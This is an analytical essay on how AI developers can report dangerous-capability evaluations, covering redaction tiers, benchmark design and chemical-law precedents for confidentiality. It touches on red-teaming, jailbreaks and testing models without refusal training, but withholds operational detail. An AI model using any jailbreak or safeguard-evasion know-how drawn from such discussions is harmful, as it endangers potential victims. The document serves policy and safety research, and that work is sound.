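# Designing AI risk disclosures that inform without spreading dangerous details

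## What risk disclosures contain, who reads them and why details are withheld

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A risk disclosure is what a company chooses to tell outsiders about the results. It is usually a long public document, sometimes with passages removed, and companies sometimes give a fuller version to a government or an invited expert. Too much detail could help an attacker, but if a company discloses too little, it can present a worrying result as reassuring without outsiders noticing. Regulators of industrial chemicals and pesticides have dealt with a similar conflict for about fifty years.

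### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can help with serious harm. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. The threats they most often test for are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction.

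In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorted methods of biology testing into three types. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that a developer can repeat on every new model. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model, changing their approach as they go. In a controlled trial, two groups do the same task, one with the model and the other with ordinary tools such as internet search. The trial measures uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines for harmful uses as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

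The three forms can give different impressions of the same ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) includes results from two of them. On a virology benchmark with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Biology specialists who red-teamed the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insight of the kind a world-leading specialist could provide. Of three chemists, two rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0.

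The largest public controlled trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Although AI models already beat experts on biology benchmarks at the time, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. But so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A developer could accurately summarize this trial as either "no significant difference" or "probably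 some uplift", and someone who read only the summary would not know that the other was also accurate. The models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

A low score can also be hard to interpret, because it may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and effort to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Refusals lower scores, so results from the public version alone would have reflected both what the model can do and how often it refuses.

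### The model report and its readers

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic publishes one with each model release. Its September 2026 report has more than 200 pages, about sixteen of them on chemical and biological tests. Less often, the company also publishes a risk report covering all its models. The public copy of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted.

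McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, the number of questions and how they were graded, the exact model version and how its capabilities were elicited, the scores and their uncertainty, how people performed on the same test, and the reasoning from scores to a conclusion. The criteria apply only to reporting, so a company can run a poor test and still meet the standard if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is poor.

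AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their risk tests. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies had disclosed about recent models. Anthropic described its biology tests in twelve pages, including thresholds, human scores and elicitation. xAI covered its biology and chemistry benchmarks in one page. Meta stated that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help attackers, but did not describe the tests' method or scope. DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no such tests.

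Whether a missing detail matters depends on who is reading, and on what that reader has to decide.

| Reader | A decision this reader must make | Detail the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to believe the company's safety claim, and whether to press for stricter rules | The conclusion in plain words, how sure the company is, and who outside it has checked |
| Independent researchers | Whether the conclusion follows from the tests | Methods, sample questions, scores, and the score that would have changed the conclusion |
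| Other developers | Whether their own models need the same tests and safeguards | Elicitation methods and the kinds of weakness found |
| Outside evaluators | Which further tests to run, and whether to vouch for the company's conclusion | Access to the model, its safeguards and the company's internal results |
| Governments | Whether to step in before a release, or prepare defences | The full threat scenario, its severity and its likely timing |

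The public can make most of its decisions without any laboratory detail. Independent researchers are harder to serve because their questions are about method and they work from public information, so anything a company tells them it also tells everyone else. Yet some of the information they lack is harmless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's model report of November 2026 and agreed that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that readers still could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state such numbers in advance, which need not reveal any biological detail.

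Outside evaluators, whom a developer allows to test a model, often before release, need far more than a document. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides their needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They tend to get too little of all three. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo, which both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, had less than a week. Under these limits, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability or overstate the danger of a harmless one.

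The timing of a disclosure matters to governments as much as its content. McCaslin and colleagues argue that early evidence leaves time to build defences. They argue that it matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because a company can rarely take back such a release.

### Grounds for withholding

Companies give several reasons for leaving things out, and often more than one at once.

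Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for withholding details. A description of training data or of an expensive in-house benchmark can save a competitor months of work. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may also be able to work out parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

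Hazardous content is withheld for a different reason, to protect possible victims of an attack. An information hazard is the risk that true information, such as a working laboratory protocol, will spread to people who could use it to do harm. An attention hazard arises when a report could point malicious people towards a promising method or an especially useful model, even without giving any technical detail. In their March 2025 *Issue Brief* on reporting biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies therefore advised against drawing attention to models that combine dangerous knowledge with inadequate safeguards. These hazards seldom justify cutting a whole test from a report, though. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question with the pathogen and the genetic change blacked out, and a reader can still see how hard the question is and what sort of answer it requires.

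A company may also withhold details to protect its safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, because anyone who knows how testers got past a filter can try the same method. Companies should withhold these details only temporarily. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as twelve months.

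Developers also have reason to withhold test questions. Published questions can end up in the text on which later models train, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), when OpenAI tested its Astra model in 2026, it built an internal test from recently disclosed software flaws because such contamination can distort results on public benchmarks. This is a sound reason to withhold the wording of questions and answers, but not to hide how many questions there were, who graded the answers or how the model did.

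Developers may also want to withhold details to avoid embarrassment, though this is not a legitimate ground and no company would cite it for a redaction. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from worrying model behaviour among the risks a developer takes by opening up to evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Bad news about an AI model is harder to separate from hazardous detail than bad news about a painkiller, because the result that most embarrasses a developer (the model gives real help with a weapon) also has the most dangerous supporting evidence.

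A disclosure should state why a detail is withheld, because the omission alone doesn't reveal the reason and each reason justifies a different kind of secrecy. A developer can show a trade secret to a government under a duty of confidence but has good cause to keep it from rivals. Hazardous biological information may be safe to share with a rival's security team but unsafe to publish on a website, now or in ten years. A flaw in a filter needs to stay secret until someone fixes it. The Frontier Model Forum sometimes groups these reasons together. In one sentence, it recommends keeping the details of specialised training data private because of misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. A reader cannot tell from that list whether the data would be dangerous if shared with a vetted scientist or merely valuable to a competitor.

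### The comparison with chemical regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) routinely has to decide whether companies' secrecy is justified. It administers the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, passed in 1976 and amended in 2016, and the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the pesticide law. Companies submit information about their products under both laws and may make a confidentiality claim for the parts they want kept from the public. If the claim is valid, the material counts as confidential business information (CBI), the US legal term for commercial information that a regulator must keep secret. Claiming confidentiality for information that does not qualify is overclaiming. As EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA* explains, the agency must now review many of the claims made under that law,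 and it publishes statistics on the reviews. These statistics are a rare measure of how often companies overclaim.

AI developers and chemical companies have similar incentives when deciding what to withhold. A chemical company knows far more about its product than the EPA does, and it chooses which lines to mark secret. It risks little by marking too many unless an official asks why. An AI developer has, if anything, more control, since it often designs, runs and interprets the test as well as deciding what to cut. Toxicologists have standard protocols, so an expert can infer much of the method from a test's name. AI developers had no widely used standard even for documenting their tests when McCaslin and colleagues proposed one in 2025.

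Chemical disclosure rules are a weaker precedent for AI redactions that protect public safety. Chemical companies' secrecy claims mostly protect commercially valuable information, such as formulas, processes and customer lists. If an official wrongly releases this information, the company loses money. An AI developer's redactions may protect the public, and if an official wrongly releases a weapons protocol, people outside the company are put at risk and nobody can recall the document. A rule that settles doubtful cases in favour of disclosure is therefore much riskier for hazardous AI findings than for most chemical secrets. The lessons from chemical disclosure still apply almost unchanged to an AI company's trade secrets.

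The difference also affects who can check a claim. An EPA reviewer who doubts that a formula is secret can ask whether competitors already know it. A reviewer judging whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon needs rare expertise and access to the paragraph. Chemical companies give the EPA the full text along with their confidentiality claims, but an AI developer that cuts a passage from a voluntary model report may not have shown the original to anyone outside the company.

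## Sorting the details of an evaluation by how much they could help an attacker

To redact a report sensibly, a developer has to judge what an attacker would gain from each part and what other readers would lose without it. Most parts are fairly easy to sort because they are much more useful to one group than the other. Elicitation is the hardest to sort because it is very useful to both.

### What each part of a report gives away

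A threat model describes who might attack, what they would try and where an AI model would help them. An outline of one would be little help to an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample outline about novices with roughly $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, who struggle with specialised laboratory techniques. A full threat model goes through the attack step by step and marks where people usually fail, so an attacker could use it as a plan. Readers can do without that detail, but they need the outline to judge what an evaluation's results mean. If the likely attacker is a trained biologist, for example, an AI model's failure to help novices is not reassuring.

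Test questions vary more in how much they could help an attacker. A question can be hazardous even without its answer, because it shows that specialists think a particular change to a pathogen is worth asking about. The answer key is usually more hazardous, since experts have checked it. Readers who see no questions cannot judge the test, but a redacted example like the one described earlier helps a lot.

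Transcripts, the records of what testers asked and what the model replied, are especially hazardous when the model did well, because they contain dangerous help and an expert's grade confirming that it is right. But without them, readers cannot see whether a high-scoring answer was insightful or merely fluent. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much risky biomedical detail AI models reveal under pressure, has a policy of releasing sample responses with placeholders for restricted names, settings and procedures, along with the full grading rules. Readers can then check how the graders reasoned without learning anything they could use in a laboratory.

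Elicitation details show an attacker how to get more out of a model. Anyone with an account can use a good prompt, but only someone able to train the model can use a recipe for extra training. Readers also need these details to interpret a low score, because performance varies a great deal with prompts, tools, time and scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), as the Washington think tank CSIS stresses in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which individual techniques raised models' benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

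An average score doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack, and without any scores, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Scores for each topic are more sensitive because they can show which steps of an attack the model is good at.

Details of weaknesses in safeguards are the most immediately useful to an attacker, because using a published jailbreak (a prompt or trick that gets round a model's safeguards) takes no scientific training. Leaving out the exact wording of a jailbreak takes little away from other readers, as long as they learn how many testers tried, for how long, how often they succeeded and how harmful the answers were. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with aggregate results for the public and detailed evidence for affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

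### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The AI industry attempted this sorting in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which came out of expert discussions among the Forum's member companies. It starts with a precautionary approach, under which information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

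| Tier | Who may see it | Entries that depend on the result | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, limitations, and the methods and results of public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed analysis and interpretation, elicitation | Detailed methods |
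| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities | Training data used to improve biology scores, private test sets |

The Forum puts eleven of the eighteen entries in the public tier, but a company that follows the tiers exactly still has some discretion over more than half of the list. The Forum marks eight entries across the three tiers as dependent on the result, and its footnotes let companies be vaguer about two more, the sub-field of biology and the participants' backgrounds.

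The Forum restricts some details more than the hazard seems to require. It reserves detailed interpretation of results for trusted networks, although it allows some high-level interpretation in public. Yet independent researchers most need to check the reasoning from a score to a conclusion, and much of that reasoning contains no biology. The Forum also wants the detailed methods of uplift studies kept within trusted networks or private. The paper on the trial with 153 novices disclosed more than that, and without its step-by-step results readers would have seen only the headline finding.

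Elicitation is in the trusted-network tier because the experts did not reach enough consensus to make it public, although a Forum footnote records that many of them wanted companies to publish it. As a compromise, a company might publish the number of hours its staff spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model could use tools. Hours are a poor substitute, since a team can spend 500 hours on prompts that don't work. Separating generic techniques from specialised ones would be better. Letting a model use a calculator, or taking the best of five answers, is ordinary practice in AI research, and an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that a company did it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the exact prompts and the biological data used for extra training.

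The Forum's one exception to keeping training data details private is that a developer may want to announce that it has left out certain material, such as virology. Some developers leave it out, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but they have to guess what to exclude because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Other people can also train a downloadable model on the missing material later. The announcement gives an attacker very little help, but a list of the excluded papers would give far more.

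Specific vulnerabilities are the only entry the Forum describes releasing later, once they are fixed or a set period has passed. It gives twelve months as an example without explaining why, and the right delay depends on the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to fix a flaw within days, which would make a year of secrecy too long. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't fix their copies, and the flaw may be just as useful to an attacker after a year. A fix is therefore a better trigger for release than a date, although with a date the company at least has to reconsider whether to publish.

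### When the result decides how much to publish

How much to publish depends partly on the results. A company normally names the model it tested, but the Forum advises against publishing the name if the test uncovers an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level.

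Some experts told the Forum that companies should be more open than usual when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that there is less to hide in this case, because the tests have found nothing that would help an attacker. Outsiders also need more detail to review such a claim.

The need for outside review is a better reason to be open about negative results than the argument that there is less to hide. One clear success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures show only that the testers did not find a way to make it succeed. The strength of a claim of inability therefore depends on how hard they tried, so readers most need details of elicitation when the result is negative. But a hazardous test question is still hazardous if the model got it wrong, and a model released next year may get it right. Disclosure of a negative result should cover the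 effort, methods and scores, but not automatically the questions.

Because of this asymmetry, outsiders see the least detail about the most serious findings. A company could also avoid the stricter standard by saying that it is adding safeguards as a precaution, without ever claiming that its model lacks the capability. And if a company deletes certain details only when the news is bad, readers can infer bad news from the deletion. Blacking out the name of a biology sub-field, for instance, would suggest that the model did alarmingly well in some part of biology.

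A company can avoid that signal by deciding which categories to withhold before it runs the test, and withholding them whatever the result. It should also say which categories it withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log that lists the categories of withheld material and a date for reviewing each restriction, because an exception for hazardous information could otherwise become "a cover for selective opacity". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes an explanation of how security and misuse risks affected what the evaluator disclosed.

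### When a score is itself a hazard

A reader could decide from a numerical result that trying to culture a virus is worthwhile, or learn which model to use, even though the result doesn't explain how to do it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models could enable people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. The researchers described this finding as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, since it could encourage people who had assumed that they lacked the expertise. They published it anyway, in aggregate and without operational detail, reasoning that people working on biosecurity needed early evidence that lack of expertise was becoming a weaker barrier.

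Scores for named models could be more useful to an attacker. The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems, and reported the results in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. These results were an important warning, but they also ranked AI models by how well they give advice on virology.

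The Forum would allow such a ranking, because it accepts naming a model that is already available to the public. It concedes that this may increase the hazard, but argues that it also gives outside security experts a chance to reduce it. This argument works for a model on a company's own servers, where the company can add a filter. It works much less well for a downloadable model with weak safeguards, because attackers who see the score learn of a tool they can use at once. An unreleased model is the easiest case, because an attacker who reads about a high score cannot yet use the model unless it is stolen.

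A score alone is most hazardous when it identifies a model that attackers can already get, that has weak safeguards, and that is more capable than people realised. That is also when governments and defenders most need to know about it. One way to handle this conflict is to tell the public that some available models have passed a threshold, but give the names and ranking to trusted networks first. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a channel through which developers can share information about dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats.

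### Harmless pieces that add up

Tiers sort one category of information at a time, but an attacker can combine details from several documents. Suppose that a report blacks out the virus in a sample question but gives the sub-field elsewhere. The acknowledgements thank a specialist who has published on only two viruses, and a footnote mentions a laboratory safety level that applies to just one of them. A reader can work out the virus from these details even though no single line names it.

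The pieces can also come from different organisations. One group might publish the steps at which attackers usually fail, another the scores of several models on each step, and a third a general account of how testers got past one model's filters. Each publication could pass a careful review, but an attacker who read all three would know which model to use, what to use it for and how to start. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each contained some useful details that the other two lacked. Researchers can learn from all three, but no single company controls what a reader could piece together from them.

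A collection of public documents can be more sensitive than any document in it. SecureBio helped write a public set of biology questions, described below, from papers in PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Anyone who wants the collection of papers has to fill in a form, list their institutions and collaborators, and agree not to pass it on. Specialists chose the papers for their relevance to biological weapons, so the collection would save an attacker a lot of searching. This is presumably the reason for the restrictions, although SecureBio does not give one on the form.

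A reviewer who approves a report one passage at a time will miss such combinations. The reviewer needs to read the whole draft alongside the company's earlier reports and what other developers have published about similar tests. This is slow and will never catch every combination, because some of the pieces do not exist yet. These limits are a good reason to be careful with identifying details, such as names and exact settings, which make it easy to link documents.

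### How benchmark makers handle dangerous questions

A test of hazardous knowledge can spread that knowledge through its own questions. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a test that any researcher could use, so they wrote substitutes for the dangerous questions. Their 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ask about knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Some cover precursor knowledge, which people have to learn before the dangerous part. Others cover topics in the same field that stop just short of the sensitive material. The rest cover single components of a weapon or attack, but not how to combine them.

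Specialists then screened the questions and flagged any that seemed sensitive, which the team removed immediately. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

With this method, a model might do well on the substitutes and badly on the real thing, or the reverse. Li and colleagues could test this because they had withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on both the public and the withheld biology questions, before and after training the models to forget hazardous knowledge. On the public questions, the models' accuracy fell from 65.5% and 76.3% to 29.3% and 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Their accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to their accuracy on the public ones, both before and after the training.

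This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only two fairly small models. With 122 questions, a score also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so moderate differences could go unnoticed. The benchmark measures only knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Other developers could still copy the design by publishing harmless questions, keeping a small dangerous set private, and reporting how closely the two scores agree. This would give readers some reason to trust the public part.

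SecureBio's virology test leaves out a small part of the field that SecureBio judged too hazardous. For the rest, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed them, and the team dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. The test covers only standard techniques in everyday use for beneficial research, so it measures how well a model solves practical virology problems, but not directly how much the model would help with the most dangerous work.

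Model reports have to state this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. It also uses a newer benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Because this test is closer to the real threat, its questions need more protection.

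Information hazards also affect which studies researchers run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, risk breaking national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Relevant data is also often classified. Because of these gaps in the evidence, readers would remain quite uncertain about the real risk even if a company published everything it had.

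### The case that secrecy protects little

Sceptics argue that much of this information is already public, and that the rest is useless to anyone without skill. They are often right about what is public, and Li and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they included topics that a low-skilled person could readily look up online. If a competent searcher can find a fact in an afternoon, deleting it from a report mostly inconveniences honest readers. But the company's evaluation also created information that didn't exist before, including a transcript of the model's best answer, a list of jailbreaks that worked and a ranking of the steps at which the model helps most.

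The argument from skill is harder to settle. Li and colleagues respond to the common objection that an attacker's real obstacle is getting materials and equipment, not knowledge. They say that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get round it, and that knowledge of worse weapons raises the expected harm even if most attempts fail. SecureBio considers a related objection, that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed laboratory questions. It answers that tutorials, manuals and AI models can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that its test covers the problems that virologists think most require experienced help.

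The evidence supports the sceptics more on laboratory work than on computer-based tasks. The low completion rates in the trial with 153 novices suggest that practical skill was still a serious barrier in the laboratory in mid-2025, whereas novices with AI could match experts on computer-based tasks. But a published document stays available as models improve, so a developer should consider what a novice could do with a detail in a few years, when an AI model may be able to supply much of the missing skill.

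### Cybersecurity and the missing revisions

The Frontier Model Forum called its biology tiers preliminary and said it would refine them. Its *Publications* list, which runs to July 31, 2026, contains no revised version and no equivalent for cybersecurity. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) has sections on thresholds, tests, safeguards, the testing of safeguards and future work. It also notes that when each company handles elicitation its own way, without standard methods, different developers' results are difficult to compare. The Forum has experts review its own publications on AI and cyber threats before release, because they can create information hazards, but this procedure covers only its own papers and is not a guide for companies.

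Cybersecurity researchers tend to favour more openness than the biology tiers allow. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) calls on people who build AI hacking tools to publish which models and versions they tested, along with an explicit threat model of how others might modify the tool. Under the biology tiers, a full threat model would go only to trusted networks. But the paper also recommends that developers keep the weights of models with offensive abilities private and check customers' identities. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports how well models did in test environments but leaves out instructions for attacking systems in use.

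*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) goes furthest, defending its own decision to publish on the grounds that well-resourced attackers could assemble such tools anyway, so restricting access would mainly hurt defenders, regulators and buyers with small budgets. Independent researchers would also need permission from the companies whose claims they wanted to check. The paper accepts that lack of expertise is a barrier for the typical attacker, which weakens its case somewhat, because a ready-made tool would help such attackers most.

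The argument is still stronger for software than for biology. A defender who learns of a software flaw can often fix it, and may need the same details as the attacker to do so. Publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous gives defenders no comparable fix, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A cybersecurity version of the tiers could therefore make more details public and use delayed release much more often than the biology version does.

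## Safety information that companies may not keep secret

Confidentiality law usually lets a company mark a passage as secret, and an official who doubts the claim has to judge whether publishing that passage would hurt the company's business. Legislators can avoid this judgment for the facts the public needs most by listing in advance the kinds of information that companies can't keep secret. The official then only has to decide whether a passage contains a listed kind of information, and a company knows before it runs a test that it can't withhold the result. US and European chemical laws do this for safety data, but they differ in how much of a study they make public.

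### Health and safety studies under TSCA

Section 14 of TSCA (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*) generally bans disclosing confidential business information, but subsection (b) lifts the ban for health and safety studies. This exception covers chemicals that are already on the market and those that a company must test, or must notify EPA about before making. The law defines a health and safety study as any study of any effect of a chemical on health or the environment, including the underlying information.

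There are two exceptions. EPA may not release details that reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or how much of each ingredient a mixture contains. If a company tests a paint stripper on rats, for example, the public can learn that the rats developed liver damage, but not that the product is 12% solvent. A trade secret also stays protected when it appears in the same document as a study, so the company can black it out but has to leave the rest readable.

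Congress allowed EPA to release these studies but did not require it to publish them all. EPA may not cite commercial confidentiality to refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for a study, but it can leave a study unpublished if nobody requests it. A similar rule for AI would need to require publication, because outsiders can't request tests they don't know about.

The law requires more disclosure when a chemical turns out to be dangerous. EPA must disclose even a valid secret if doing so is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. If EPA bans a chemical, most confidentiality protection for information about it is presumed to end.

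### Pesticide tests under FIFRA

The pesticide law is more explicit about methods. Section 10(d) of FIFRA, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, allows the public to see all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide, as well as all information on the pesticide's effects on any organism and its behaviour in the environment.

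The exceptions cover manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and quantity of deliberately added inert ingredients (those that do not themselves act on the pest), and the methods for measuring those ingredients. EPA can still release this information if doing so is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. It must normally give the company thirty days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to stop the release. If the danger is imminent, EPA can shorten the notice to as little as ten days.

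EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* also requires companies to put confidential data in an attachment at the back of each study, with cross-references from the main text, so that the data are easy to separate. A report on an AI model could use the same layout, which would force its writers to decide early which details readers don't need.

### Two European approaches

Article 119 of the European Union's chemical law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, lists information that the European Chemicals Agency must always publish online, free of charge. The list includes the result of each toxicity study and the estimated exposure levels below which a substance should do no harm. The agency must also publish a second list of information, including study summaries, trade names and the tonnage range, unless it accepts a company's reason for keeping an item secret. Neither list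 includes the full study report. Anyone can therefore see what a study found, but a company can sometimes withhold the summary that would help a reader judge the study's quality.

For pesticides, a separate EU rule on environmental information requires more disclosure. EU institutions can normally refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless a public interest outweighs the harm. When the information relates to emissions into the environment, a 2006 regulation presumes that the public interest outweighs the harm, so the institutions do not weigh the two. Disclosure therefore depends heavily on what counts as an emission.

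The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe* (2016) and a companion judgment that day settled much of the question of which safety information companies may not keep secret. The companion case began when a Dutch bee-protection group asked for 84 documents on pesticides. The Dutch authority agreed to release 35 of them, including laboratory studies of an insecticide's effects on bees, and the manufacturer, Bayer, objected. The Court held that spraying a pesticide is an emission, like smoke from a factory. It also held that information on emissions includes information that lets the public check whether the regulator assessed them correctly. But it excluded purely hypothetical emissions, such as those in a test with a dose far above the permitted maximum.

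The Court also limited which information counts as relating to emissions. In the Greenpeace case, two groups sought withheld parts of a report on the weedkiller glyphosate. Those parts described its impurities and the composition of products containing it. The General Court, a lower court, ruled for the groups in 2013 because the information had a "sufficiently direct" link to emissions. The Court of Justice sent the case back and called for a stricter test, since nearly everything about a pesticide has some link to its release. The groups lost in November 2018, as Campbell and Burchi report in *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization* (2018).

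Requests for safety studies were more successful. *The General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies* (Morvillo, 2019) describes two cases against the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic", while EFSA had found it unlikely to cause cancer, partly on the basis of unpublished company studies. In one case, four members of the European Parliament asked to see the cancer studies. EFSA released raw data and findings but withheld the sections on methods and on "results and discussion", saying that people could check its assessment without them. In the other case, an environmental consultant asked for two studies, both on pregnant rabbits, that EFSA had used to set a safe daily intake.

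EFSA argued that laboratory conditions were nothing like normal exposure, so the studies were not about emissions. In March 2019 the General Court annulled both refusals. It held that a study's purpose was decisive, and that these studies were meant to show how glyphosate could affect health under the worst realistic conditions.

Testing an AI model without its refusal training examines a bad but realistic case, because people do get past safeguards, and thieves could steal a model and retrain it. The General Court's reasoning would therefore count in favour of publishing the result, even if the developer made an argument like EFSA's, that the test is hypothetical because customers never get that version.

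### Is the chemical's name part of the study?

If a study doesn't name the chemical it tested, workers can't tell whether they handle that chemical, and scientists can't compare the result with other research. But the name may be the manufacturer's most valuable secret in the study, because it can show competitors what a new product contains.

EPA's rules favor disclosure. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 720.3 Definitions*, which covers notices about new chemicals, chemical identity is "always part of" a health and safety study. EPA (2010) announced that it expected to reject secrecy claims for chemical names in these studies unless the name itself disclosed process information or the proportions of a mixture. Industry objected. An article in the Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged EPA to reconsider, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, made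 its case in a white paper. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2012) replied that the Council wanted to balance competing interests where Congress had already set a rule.

The statute gives companies some support by allowing them to protect formulas, "including molecular structures", that disclose a manufacturing process. An expert can sometimes infer how a chemical was made from its structure. This isn't possible for every chemical, so a company should have to show that it is for the one in question.

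EPA has not always enforced these limits on secrecy. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental non-profit, checked EPA's decisions in early 2020. His article, *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, reports that EPA had let companies hide the chemical's name in at least 23 notices of substantial risk, which companies must file when they learn of a serious danger. In 13 of these, the company's paperwork showed that the chemical was already on the market. Denison was a critic of the agency, but his count comes from EPA's published decisions and files.

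In 2023 EPA wrote a single rule for confidentiality claims under TSCA. EPA's *703.3 Definitions* (2023) keeps the older definition of a study but leaves out four kinds of detail:

- the name of the submitting company, and of the laboratory if the two are closely linked
- the company's internal product codes
- the names of laboratory staff and private information about participants
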